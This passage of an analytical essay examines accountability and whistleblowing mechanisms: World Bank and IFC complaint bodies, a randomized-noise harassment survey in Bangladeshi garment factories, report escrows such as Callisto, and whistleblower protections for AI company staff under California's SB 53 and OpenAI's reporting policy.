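The Bank's president nominates Panel members after consulting the directors, who appoint them. Each member serves a single five-year term, and only the directors can remove a member, for cause. Nobody who has worked for the World Bank Group, even as a consultant, can join until two years after leaving. Former members may never work for the Group.

Without the lifetime ban, a member might have a 20% chance of a later Bank job worth $500,000 more than the alternatives. If a severe report cut that chance to 5%, writing it would cost the member $75,000 on average. The ban reduces this cost, *b* in the earlier model, to zero, and the single term likewise removes the cost of losing a chance at reappointment. People inside and outside the Bank overwhelmingly told reviewers that the non-renewable term was the most important protection of the Panel's independence.

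The rules have gaps. A former Panel member can still go to another development bank, or to a consulting firm that depends on Bank contracts. The president controls the nominations, so the head of the organisation under investigation helps choose its investigators. Conflict-of-interest rules cover the Panel's leadership but not its staff, according to the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) of an independent task force that the Group's boards engaged to study merging its complaint bodies. Staff who draft the Panel's findings may well hope for jobs in the departments they are writing about.

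### A road in Uganda

Residents along a road that the Bank was helping Uganda upgrade told the Panel that construction workers were sexually abusing girls, some of whom became pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding in 2015, before the Panel had finished investigating. According to Bank Information Center, the Panel's investigation exposed serious failures across the Bank in managing the risk of gender-based violence. The Bank then appointed an outside task force on the problem and paid for services to protect and support children in the area.

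Down To Earth's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints*, by legal academics who helped to establish the Panel, counts a Ugandan road case involving risks to women and children among the successes. Cancelling a loan does not by itself make a case successful, because the lender also loses its influence over the borrower. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction* (2025), a study by a group that supports complainants, describes how the Asian Development Bank cancelled a loan in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, after complaints about seized land. Nobody could then press it to repair the damage. In Uganda, by contrast, the World Bank continued to pay for help after it stopped funding the road.

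### Schools in Kenya

The Panel does not cover the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Complaints about IFC go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which began work in 1999. IFC invested in Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya.

In September 2020 CAO opened a case on its own initiative about child sexual abuse at the schools. The Panel could not have done so, because it needs a request from affected people or from the directors. A child abused by a teacher is unlikely to write to an office in Washington, so CAO's power to open a case without a complaint was probably decisive.

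IFC's conduct made the case contentious. Devex's *What World Bank reforms mean for its watchdog* describes a media investigation that accused IFC of trying to hinder CAO's work. IFC sold its stake in the company in 2022, while CAO was still investigating. The task force found that cases in which IFC has left the investment are among CAO's hardest, because IFC has little influence over a former client and disagrees with CAO about whether it must then repair the harm itself. In its 2024 action plan for Bridge, IFC agreed to fund support for survivors directly. CAO was still monitoring that plan in March 2026, five and a half years after it opened the case.

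The Uganda case should have alerted IFC to the danger. But the Bank and IFC had separate staff, policies and complaint bodies, and a lesson learned at one did not automatically reach the other, much as United's warning about the Dulles approach never reached TWA.

### How many complaints lead to a remedy

The Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries by May 2026, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is about six a year. The Bank's management runs its own Grievance Redress Service, which handles hundreds of complaints a year. The service may settle many small disputes faster than the Panel could, but it publishes too little about each one for outsiders to tell.

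The most complete figures on outcomes come from Accountability Counsel, which traced complaints to the Panel, CAO and similar bodies at other development institutions through 2022. A commitment here is an explicit promise by the lender or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,796 | 100% |
| Found eligible | 448 | 25% |
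| Led to at least one commitment | 255 | 14% |
| Led to at least one completed commitment | 174 | 10% |

Eligible complaints more often lead to a completed commitment, but the study gives inconsistent figures for the share that do, 31% in its summary and 43% in its main text. The 43% comes from a count that includes complaints the mechanisms later merged. Even the lower figure overstates how many people received a full remedy, because a single new staff manual counts as a completed commitment.

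The study found 412 commitments in Panel cases, of which 284 (69%) were complete, compared with 50% in CAO cases. The Panel's rate may be higher only because Bank management usually decides whether it has kept its own commitments, while CAO monitors IFC's. If the true rate in Panel cases were also 50%, management would have had to report nearly four in ten of the incomplete commitments as complete to reach 69%.

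A case in Kenya shows how much management and complainants can disagree about whether problems have been fixed. Maasai families displaced by the Olkaria geothermal project complained to the Panel, which confirmed several failings in their resettlement. Management later reported that it had completed every action, including five extra houses. Residents told the researchers that 14 families had needed homes and that the five houses were inadequate. Management answered that the Kenyan power company's promises were outside management's plan and the Bank's oversight.

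The kind of remedy also depends on the procedure. Across all the mechanisms, 169 of 176 promises to change a bank's processes came from investigations, while 50 of 69 promises of cash came from mediation. A family that mainly wants payment for its fields may therefore do better with mediation, though nobody will rule on what the Bank did wrong. The comparison is rough because people who choose mediation may have different grievances.

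### Delay, reprisals and the power to order a remedy

One person who complained about the Bujagali dam in Uganda told Accountability Counsel's researchers that many colleagues had died while waiting. The task force, however, found that the Panel generally completes its investigations on time. Both can be right because, across the mechanisms, monitoring promises usually takes longer than all the steps that led to them, so a family can still wait years even when the investigation finishes on time.

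Interviewees described retaliation, violence or threats in 21 of the 25 complaints that the researchers examined. The sample was not random, and most of the communities had help from campaign groups, so the true rate could be higher or lower. In Nepal, a man protesting against a Bank-financed power line spent two nights in police custody. Confidentiality gives complainants little protection when officials already know which families live along the route.

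The Bank says it does not tolerate reprisals. Campaigners say it rarely has the means to detect or prevent them, but can exert influence when it chooses to. At Bujagali, a strongly worded letter from the Bank led the company to stop its intimidation at once. This is probably easiest while the Bank still has money to pay out, which is another reason for families to complain early.

The Panel's lack of power over remedies is harder to defend. Other development banks let their equivalents recommend what management should do, and most of these bodies have a wider mandate to check that management does it. In response, the directors have let the Panel verify some action plans since 2020, with their permission each time. David Malpass, then the Bank's president, promised that the 2020 reforms would give communities "further recourse" (World Bank, 2020). Verification would help in a case like Olkaria,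 where the two sides disagree about what management has done, but it would not help families whose losses were left out of the plan.

The Panel has defended its strict entry conditions because it regards itself as a last resort and fears a flood of cases if people no longer have to approach management first. The task force disagreed, since the Grievance Redress Service already handles a large number of complaints and many people seem willing to use it. The Panel also underspent its budget by an average of roughly 10 to 15% between the 2022 and 2025 financial years, so it probably has room for more cases.

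### Principle 31

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for grievance mechanisms outside the courts. The eighth is meant mainly for mechanisms that a company runs at its own sites.

| Criterion | What it asks | How the Panel does |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Do the people it serves trust it, and does it answer for its fairness? | Well, thanks to the career rules, though directors must authorise each investigation |
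| Accessible | Do people know of it and get help to use it? | Poorly |
| Predictable | Are the steps, times and possible outcomes clear? | Well up to the investigation, less well afterwards |
| Equitable | Can complainants get the information and advice they need? | Unevenly, since management has lawyers and many complainants have none |
| Transparent | Does it keep people informed and publish its work? | Well |
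| Rights-compatible | Do outcomes respect human rights? | Partly, since it applies Bank policies and not human rights law |
| A source of continuous learning | Do its cases prevent later harm? | Partly, as Uganda and Bridge show |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Does it consult its users and settle grievances by talking? | Partly, through mediation |

Access is the most serious weakness. Borrowers have no duty to tell anyone that the Panel exists, and a farmer affected by a road may not know that the Bank helped pay for it. Similarly, someone wrongly denied a loan by an AI system may not know whose model it was. The task force also found the Panel's entry conditions more restrictive than those of comparable bodies.

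Complainants are at a disadvantage even after an investigation. Before the Bank publishes the report, they can read it in full only at the Bank's office in their country, over two working days. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not make copies. People who read with difficulty, or who live a day's journey away, will struggle to comment on an action plan under those terms.

The criteria in Principle 31 mainly concern procedure, so a mechanism could satisfy most of them and still leave the thirty families without their fields. The task force added a criterion on whether a mechanism contributes to repairing harm, and dropped those on rights and dialogue, which it considered either covered elsewhere or unsuited to fact-finding. Under the new criterion, it found that many Panel cases had led management to act, but that limits on the Panel's mandate restricted how much the Panel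 could contribute to repair.

### From three bodies to one

Before 2020, people lost the right to complain once the Bank had paid out 95% of a loan, even if the damage appeared later. A World Bank (2020) resolution introduced the 15-month period for new projects, along with mediation and the verification of action plans. A separate resolution adopted with it placed the Panel and the new Dispute Resolution Service within one Accountability Mechanism. *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* quotes a campaigner who told Devex that she expected everyone to be "back to the drawing board in a few years". In January 2025 the directors changed the structure again, removing the mechanism's head so that both parts reported to them separately.

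In June 2026 the Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) argued that one body would be easier for complainants to use, and promised not to weaken existing protections. A merger might also help the Bank and IFC learn from each other. But Bretton Woods Project reported in July that the Bank had published the task force's final report only after the vote and had not yet written the new body's policies. The three existing bodies keep their old rules in the meantime.

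That June the board also set aside CAO's finding that IFC broke its own standards by investing in six Cambodian microfinance lenders, whose practices led to borrowers losing their land. The board let IFC write a special action plan and barred CAO from taking up other microfinance complaints, according to TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (2026). IFC argued that its sustainability standards do not govern microfinance. Advocates for affected communities wrote the article, and they call the decision unprecedented and report that CAO's head resigned over it.

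There may be a reasonable argument about which standards apply to microfinance, but IFC's directors oversee its investments, so they were ruling on their own supervision. Enron's audit committee would have done the same if it had taken up Watkins's complaint. Rules on investigators' careers don't protect against this, because they don't restrict the people who receive the findings.

The boards have also had to appoint acting heads until the merger is complete. Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Panel, became acting head of CAO in August, according to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's *Designation of Acting CAO Director General* (2026). The World Bank (2026) announced that Sabine Bernabè, who also runs the Bank's evaluation group, is acting head of dispute resolution. A permanent head of dispute resolution must have been outside the World Bank Group for at least two years.

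In Eurodad's *CSOs call on the World Bank Group to commit to a participatory* selection process, more than 50 civil society groups asked for a formal role in choosing the merged body's head, as they had in choosing the head of CAO. The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026) reports that the boards appointed Um Woo-chong in November, with a start date of 18 January 2027. Um joined the Asian Development Bank in 1993 and was its managing director general from 2021 to 2024. The Panel's two-year rule would not have excluded Um, because it counts only service in the World Bank Group, not management jobs at other development banks.

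## Garment workers in Bangladesh: reports a worker can deny having made

Confidentiality did little to protect families along a World Bank power line, because officials already knew who lived there. A sewing machine operator whose supervisor hits her has the same problem. If she complains to the company and an inspector visits her team the following week, the supervisor can guess who complained, even if she used an anonymous company hotline.

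### Acting when nobody has complained

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this situation with three parties: a company, a supervisor who may misbehave, and a worker who sees it. The company cannot verify what the worker reports. The supervisor threatens to retaliate against the worker if the company intervenes, whereas in Tirole's model the person being observed pays for silence.

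Suppose the company inspects a team whenever someone complains and never otherwise. The supervisor tells the operator that if an inspector comes, she will lose her job. She believes him and keeps quiet, so no inspector comes and he never has to carry out the threat. The company can't distinguish his team from a well-run one.

If the company also inspects some teams that have reported nothing, an inspector's arrival no longer proves that the operator made a report. The supervisor must either punish an operator who may have kept quiet or let the matter drop. The operator also gains less by staying silent, since an inspector may come anyway. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a company that responds too faithfully to reports will stop receiving them, so it has to make the link between reports and its actions less clear. This means some inspections go to teams where nothing is wrong.

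### The telephone survey

A company can obscure the link earlier, in the record of who complained. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees, whose senior leaders wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University phoned workers from two plants outside working hours, at times when they could talk privately.

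The researchers tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245. Most of the others never answered the phone, and the company's list probably had many old numbers. The researchers then dropped all 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the recording procedure, and one interview with a worker under 18, which left 2,143. About four in five of these workers were women, and 93% of managers at the plants were men.

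The interviewers asked whether, in the past year, the worker's line supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them. For each kind of harassment they read out a list of examples, and the worker gave a single yes or no for the whole list. The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three changes to the survey:

1. **Noise.** The system recorded a random fifth of "no" answers as "yes". A "yes" always stayed a "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew that at least one in five answers would be recorded as a complaint whatever anybody said.
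2. **Rapport.** The interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies, in a short or a long version.
3. **Fewer identifying questions.** The interviewer did not ask for the worker's production team or supervisor.

The control group had none of these changes. The next table shows the control group's answers and the effect of the noise, after the researchers subtracted the complaints that the system created.

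| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Rise with noise, in percentage points | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Rise relative to the control group | 45% | 290% | 271% |
| Estimated rate across all groups with noise | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

The 290% and 271% increases are less reliable than they look because they start from only six or seven people in a control group of about 400. The percentage-point increases are a better guide, and all three are statistically significant.

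Neither of the other changes had a significant effect on its own. Leaving out the identifying questions may have increased reports of physical harassment by about three points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Building rapport may have made women more likely to report and men less likely, perhaps because every interviewer was a woman. The three changes appeared to work better together, but their combined effect was clearly larger than the sum of their separate effects only for reports of threats.

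The company's existing channels had missed most of this harassment. Among workers who said, when asked directly, that they had been sexually harassed, 68% had already reported it inside the factory. Based on the researchers' figures, those channels would have revealed that about 1.9% of workers had been sexually harassed, a quarter of the rate that the noisy survey found.

### Did the noise do it?

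Workers in the noise groups were also told that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue", which alone might have reassured them. To check, the researchers then asked everyone another sensitive question without noise, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the noise groups were no more likely than the others to answer yes, which suggests they had been responding to the noise and not to a general feeling of safety. The researchers do not consider this settled and propose a trial with the same wording in which only one answer in 100 has to be a yes.

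Confusion could also have explained the rises, since the average worker had less than seven years of schooling. Nearly 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers as having answered no, the rises shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant.

The idea of protecting respondents with noise dates from 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed letting them randomise their own answers. In one version, a worker rolls a die in private, says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. But a frightened worker who rolls a 1 can still say no. If everyone does that, only workers with a complaint say yes, and they lose their protection. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had the survey system add the noise. Workers then had to trust both the system and the interviewer, who still heard the real answer.

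### Working back to the true rate

The noise hides individual answers but leaves the overall rate recoverable. Let *p* now be the share of workers who answer yes, *g* the share of "no" answers that the system changes, and *r* the share of complaints in the records. Every real yes stays in, and a fraction *g* of the rest joins them:

*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

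If *p* is 5% and *g* is 20%, 1,000 workers produce 50 real complaints and 190 artificial ones. The recorded rate is 24%, and the formula gives (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 5%. That 5% is the share of workers willing to say yes, which may still be well below the share whom supervisors harassed.

Only 50 of the 240 recorded complaints, about 21%, are real. A supervisor who punished a worker because her name was on the list would be wrong about four times in five. The protection is incomplete, because being on the list still raises the probability that she complained from 5% to 21%, and a vindictive supervisor might act on that. It also weakens as complaints become more common. If 40% of workers said yes, 77% of the recorded complaints would be real.

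We can see what this does to the operator's decision. In a simplified form of the condition that Boudreau and colleagues use, she answers yes when

*A* + (1 − *g*)(*S* − *K*) ≥ 0

where *A* is the satisfaction of having spoken up, *S* is the good she expects a recorded complaint to do, and *K* is the retaliation she expects from it. Let *A* be 2, *S* be 3, and *K* be 10 times the supervisor's confidence that she complained. Without noise he is certain, and the sum is 2 + 3 − 10 = −5, so she says no. With noise his confidence is 21%, *K* falls to 2.1, and the sum is about 2.7. She says yes.

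The noise also protects accused supervisors, because no company could fairly dismiss one on a record that has a 79% chance of being artificial. The researchers suggest milder responses, such as sending the supervisor on a training course or looking harder at his next yearly review. Individual supervisors faced no consequences in the experiment, since senior managers saw only totals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how workers would behave if a recorded complaint could hurt a supervisor's career, in which case some might make false complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise starting with weak consequences, adding noise until people are willing to complain, and then strengthening the consequences while keeping the noise the same. Nobody has yet tried the last step at the factory.

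Noise also makes the estimate less precise, though the design can limit the loss. If the system changes each answer independently, the number of artificial complaints varies by chance, which adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to an estimate of 5% from 1,000 workers. Boudreau and colleagues instead fixed the number in advance, at two in every ten consecutive answers. Across 1,000 workers, this would cut the added error to about a third of a point. But anyone who saw three complaints in one of these groups of ten would know that at least one was real.

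### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Another technical design withholds a report until other people have accused the same person. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, observe that victims of sexual harassment are reluctant to make the first allegation, because it will be one person's word against another's, but often come forward once somebody else has. In their proposal, a victim deposits an allegation with a trusted third party, the escrow agent, who forwards it to the authorities only when a set number of other people have named the same person.

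The victim does not know whether hers is the first allegation or the one that triggers release, which also makes the allegations more credible. If three students separately describe the same behaviour by a professor, an investigator need not worry that the second and third copied the first, unless they colluded.

Some deposits will never be matched, and an escrow could even leave fewer usable complaints if people who would have reported openly deposit their allegations and wait. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors report directly at any time. They think escrows are most valuable where victims report too little and where more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing, and they list whistleblowing as a possible use.

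Callisto, an American non-profit, has run such an escrow for people in higher education who have experienced sexual assault or harassment. At first, students could ask it to notify their college only if another student named the same person. Callisto reported that 15% of the records in its escrow found a match in the 2017–18 academic year. Since a match needs at least two records, 15 matched records out of 100 would involve at most seven accused people. Callisto also said that survivors who visited its site were six times as likely to report as those who did not, but people who look for a reporting site are probably more willing to report already.

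The college no longer receives the matches. In the current system, a survivor enters her contact details, the state where the incident happened, and something that uniquely identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media account. According to Rajan, who presented the design for Callisto, only a lawyer can decrypt the data, and only after a second user has named the same person. The lawyer checks the match and contacts each survivor separately, and the survivors decide whether to take action. This removes a receiver with a reputation to protect, but a match no longer triggers an investigation by itself.

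More users should mean more matches. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* reports that Callisto had reached 38 campuses and more than half a million students by the end of the 2021–22 academic year. In autumn 2023, it opened to every college in the country. Callisto's *Our Impact* reports matches between survivors on opposite coasts and some in which three or more people named the same perpetrator, but it gives no newer match rate to compare with the 15%.

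### How often is there a second victim?

The garment survey seems to be evidence against escrows. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. The share was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They conclude that an escrow would be unlikely to help such isolated victims, and that a company that waits for two complaints would miss most cases.

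Their second point is sound, but their figures probably exaggerate the isolation. The figures cover only the workers who gave noisy answers and named their team, a median of seven per team, while whole teams averaged 53 people. At the estimated rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would include about four workers willing to report sexual harassment in the survey. An escrow open to all 53 might receive a second complaint fairly often, if workers trusted it as much as they trusted the noisy survey.

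An offender can also adapt to a rule that requires several accusers. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser who, when punishment is heavy, becomes less willing to abuse one person if he has already abused another. A victim then has reason to think that nobody else was harmed, even though she wants another accuser to support her. In the model, this tension can make reports almost uninformative and leave abuse common. One of the remedies is a lighter punishment. An escrow can spare a victim from going first, but it can't provide a second report if the offender has been careful to abuse only one person.

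### Two services for technology workers

Psst.org, which AIWI describes as a non-profit supporting whistleblowers in the technology industry, offers a digital safe where they can store what they know. Storing information early has some value even for a worker who never reports, because a record made at the time is more convincing than a memory recalled in a later dispute. To work as an escrow too, a safe needs somebody to compare the deposits. This is harder than matching phone numbers because one engineer may describe a fault by the model's name, another by the test that exposed it, and a third by the manager who told them to ignore it.

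AIWI's own service, Third Opinion, is for people at AI companies who are not yet sure that they have anything to report. An insider can ask independent experts about a concern without giving her name or revealing confidential information. She and the service choose the experts jointly, and they communicate over a secure platform. The experts are not receivers in the sense used here, because they have no power to act on what they hear. But she can safely drop a worry if they tell her it is a known and harmless quirk, or go to a regulator with more confidence if they tell her it is serious. Because the experts are not allowed to see the confidential details, they can only judge the question as she puts it.

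### An incident that three people know about

In the earlier example, a tester found that her company's model explains how to make a poison. Only three people know this: the tester, a colleague who repeated her test, and the head of the product, who wants to launch in nine days. He thinks there is a 20% chance that either of the other two will report it.

Noise of the kind used in Bangladesh would protect the tester poorly. If the head of the product saw a recorded complaint under her name, he could calculate a 56% chance that it was real, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), compared with 21% for the garment worker. The directors also need to know which model is faulty and how, so a yes or no is not enough, and a computer cannot easily invent false reports that detailed to hide the true one.

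The company could instead ask all 500 employees whether anyone had told them to hold back a safety finding, and fix the number of artificial complaints at exactly 100. If the tester and her colleague both answered yes, there would be a 96% chance of a total above 100. The directors would then know that something was probably wrong, but not who had reported it. However, a single employee who misunderstood the question could also push the total above 100, and the directors would still have to find the fault.

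An escrow does worse than a direct channel here, because both engineers would have to use it. If each engineer has a 20% chance of reporting through a direct channel, the directors hear of the fault 36% of the time. An escrow that waits for two deposits would equal that only if each engineer were 60% likely to make one. Once the reports were released, the head of the product would also know who had made them. And the two engineers already know of each other, so they could agree to report together without an escrow. Escrows are more useful to strangers with the same problem, as the sub-postmasters were when the helpline told each of them that nobody else had complained. In AI, that might mean engineers at different companies who have each seen the same fault.

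The launch date also limits how long a deposit can wait for a match. A match on the tenth day would be too late, so the tester would need to set a deadline after which the escrow agent forwards her report alone, making her a single accuser again.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's original advice suits this case better because an outside team can repeat a test on a model, whereas harassment often leaves nothing for an inspector to find. If the directors order a repeat only after a complaint, the head of the product can infer from the team's arrival a 56% chance that the tester complained. If they also order repeats for a random half of all launches, that chance falls to 29%. A random repeat could find the fault even if neither engineer had reported it.

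## Staff of AI companies: California's internal channel and OpenAI's policy

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws gave them little protection because they mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried the employees were not yet illegal.

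The letter's signatories asked companies for an anonymous process through which staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI already had an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, which it dates to April 2024, two months before the letter, in a summary of its current policy (OpenAI, 2026). But the signatories had also specified who should receive reports, and a company can promise anonymity without doing so. California legislated on both matters in 2025, and its law was much more definite about anonymity than about who receives reports.

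### What staff may report under SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. It also added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It also requires large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, to give these employees an anonymous internal channel.

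A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ basic computing operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. Other companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since.

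The section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or loss of property, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide which reading applies.

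A covered employee may report either of two things:

1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
2. The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

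The first of these would not cover the tester whose model explains how to make a poison if the poison could only kill people one glass at a time, because no single incident would harm more than 50 people, even if hundreds used the recipe. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, whereas New York protects employees who report a danger to even one person. California's law also excludes information that is already public.

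She may do better to report a broken rule. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its published safety framework and forbids it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. If the framework requires the company to act on a failed test, and the head of the product hides the result, the company has probably broken the law whether or not anyone would have died. An older provision, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports the violation to a government agency or to someone in the company with power to investigate it. She would not need to prove that she is a covered employee or estimate how many people could have died.

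Neither section protects contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that the company poses such a danger or has broken the transparency rules. But the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, so an honest belief is not enough unless the facts she knows support it.

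Suppose a failed result disappears from a shared page, and an evaluator who honestly believes somebody hid it reports this through the channel. She did not check the page's history, which shows that a colleague moved the result to another folder. She has used the channel properly, but a court might find that she lacked reasonable cause. In that case, LawAI explains, she would have no claim under the section's ban on retaliation if her managers worked out who wrote the report and dismissed her.

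This discourages staff from reporting early, half-formed suspicions, which an anonymous channel is best placed to collect. Legislators could apply the good-faith standard to both. Companies would then have to tolerate some honest mistakes but could still discipline anyone who lied.

OpenAI's policy has a similar problem because it defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. An employee who takes "good faith" to mean honesty might think the company has promised her more than it has. But the second half of the definition is generous, since she needs to believe only that a concern deserves more attention, not that it threatens more than 50 people.

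### Who runs the channel

Section 1107.1 requires "a reasonable internal process" and leaves the company to decide who runs it. LawAI warns that the company could choose its lawyers, or even an executive whom a report might accuse. A court might well call the second arrangement unreasonable, but somebody would first have to sue. By contrast, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a committee of independent directors responsible for complaints about accounting.

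The findings in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which had named a company's board as a possible receiver of reports, so the legislators knew of that alternative. The law they passed involves the board later, by requiring the company to share the reports and its responses to them with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

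Quarterly updates may reach directors too late for a decision about a launch. If directors see reports only at the end of each 91-day quarter, a report that arrives on a random day will take about 45 days on average to reach them, with about a one in ten chance of reaching them within nine days. The law allows a company to tell directors immediately, but the person who would have to tell them may be the one who wants the launch.

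If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, so they have no right to demand a copy. However, the section does not forbid anyone from showing them the report. It also does not mention accused managers who rank below officer but supervise the people handling the report.

The company must also update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. These updates help her judge when to stop relying on the internal channel and report outside the company. She can also report externally from the start, because section 1107.1 gives the same protection to reports to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

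Neither route hides her identity completely. The section does not bar a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report. A company that opens the channel only to covered employees makes this easier, because fewer people could have written the report. The rules for reports to the attorney general do not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene where a danger breaks no law, which is another reason to identify a violation if there is one.

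### A $10,000 fine

California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The maximum fine for other violations of SB 53 is $1 million.

An employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat to the company. She can recover damages, and the court may order the company to pay her legal fees. The company bears most of the burden of proof, under the same test that Trevor Murray relied on against UBS. She can also ask for an injunction at the start of the case. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If her case lasts as long as Murray's, being back at work in the meantime may be worth more to her than the damages.

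These rules help only people whose reports qualify. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Child safety concerns are unlikely to meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so an employee in her position would probably have to show that she had reported a breach of some law before the company had to prove anything.

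### A suppressed test at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), adopted on 12 January and still on the company's website in July, separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes intentional violations of company policies on testing AI. AI Safety Concerns include gaps in testing or launch procedures and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules on severe risks. If an OpenAI evaluator believed a senior executive had suppressed a failed safety test, her report could fit either category. The policy has no rule for reports that fit both, and the choice of category makes a large difference to what happens next.

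If OpenAI treats it as a safety concern, the policy encourages her to raise it first through normal business discussion, perhaps with her manager or in a launch meeting that the executive attends. She can instead go to the Compliance team at any time, openly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews the report with subject experts. It may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, and stop there. Otherwise it may escalate the report to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy uses the word "may" for each of these outcomes and states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation".

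If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct, she can also take it to Legal, human resources or security. The company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as human resources, and then with "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome" and any discipline. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough.

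| Who could stop the report | Route | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's manager | Either | Keeps it in ordinary discussion, though the policy expects managers to escalate promptly |
| Compliance | Either | Decides that the right people made the decision, or that the allegation is too vague |
| Subject-matter experts | Safety concern | Advise that the failed test did not matter |
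| Senior leadership | Safety concern | Receives the report and takes it no further |
| Safety Advisory Group | Safety concern | Considers the report and sees no reason to involve the board |
| The investigator | Misconduct | Finds no violation |
| The manager consulted on the outcome | Misconduct | Resists the finding or the discipline |

The employee can bypass her manager, but she cannot bypass Compliance with a safety concern unless she leaves the company's formal channels. Compliance staff do not launch models, so they probably have less to lose than the executive. How much less depends on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them, which the policy does not explain. It also does not require the experts to be independent of the executive. The check for conflicts of interest appears only in the procedure for misconduct.

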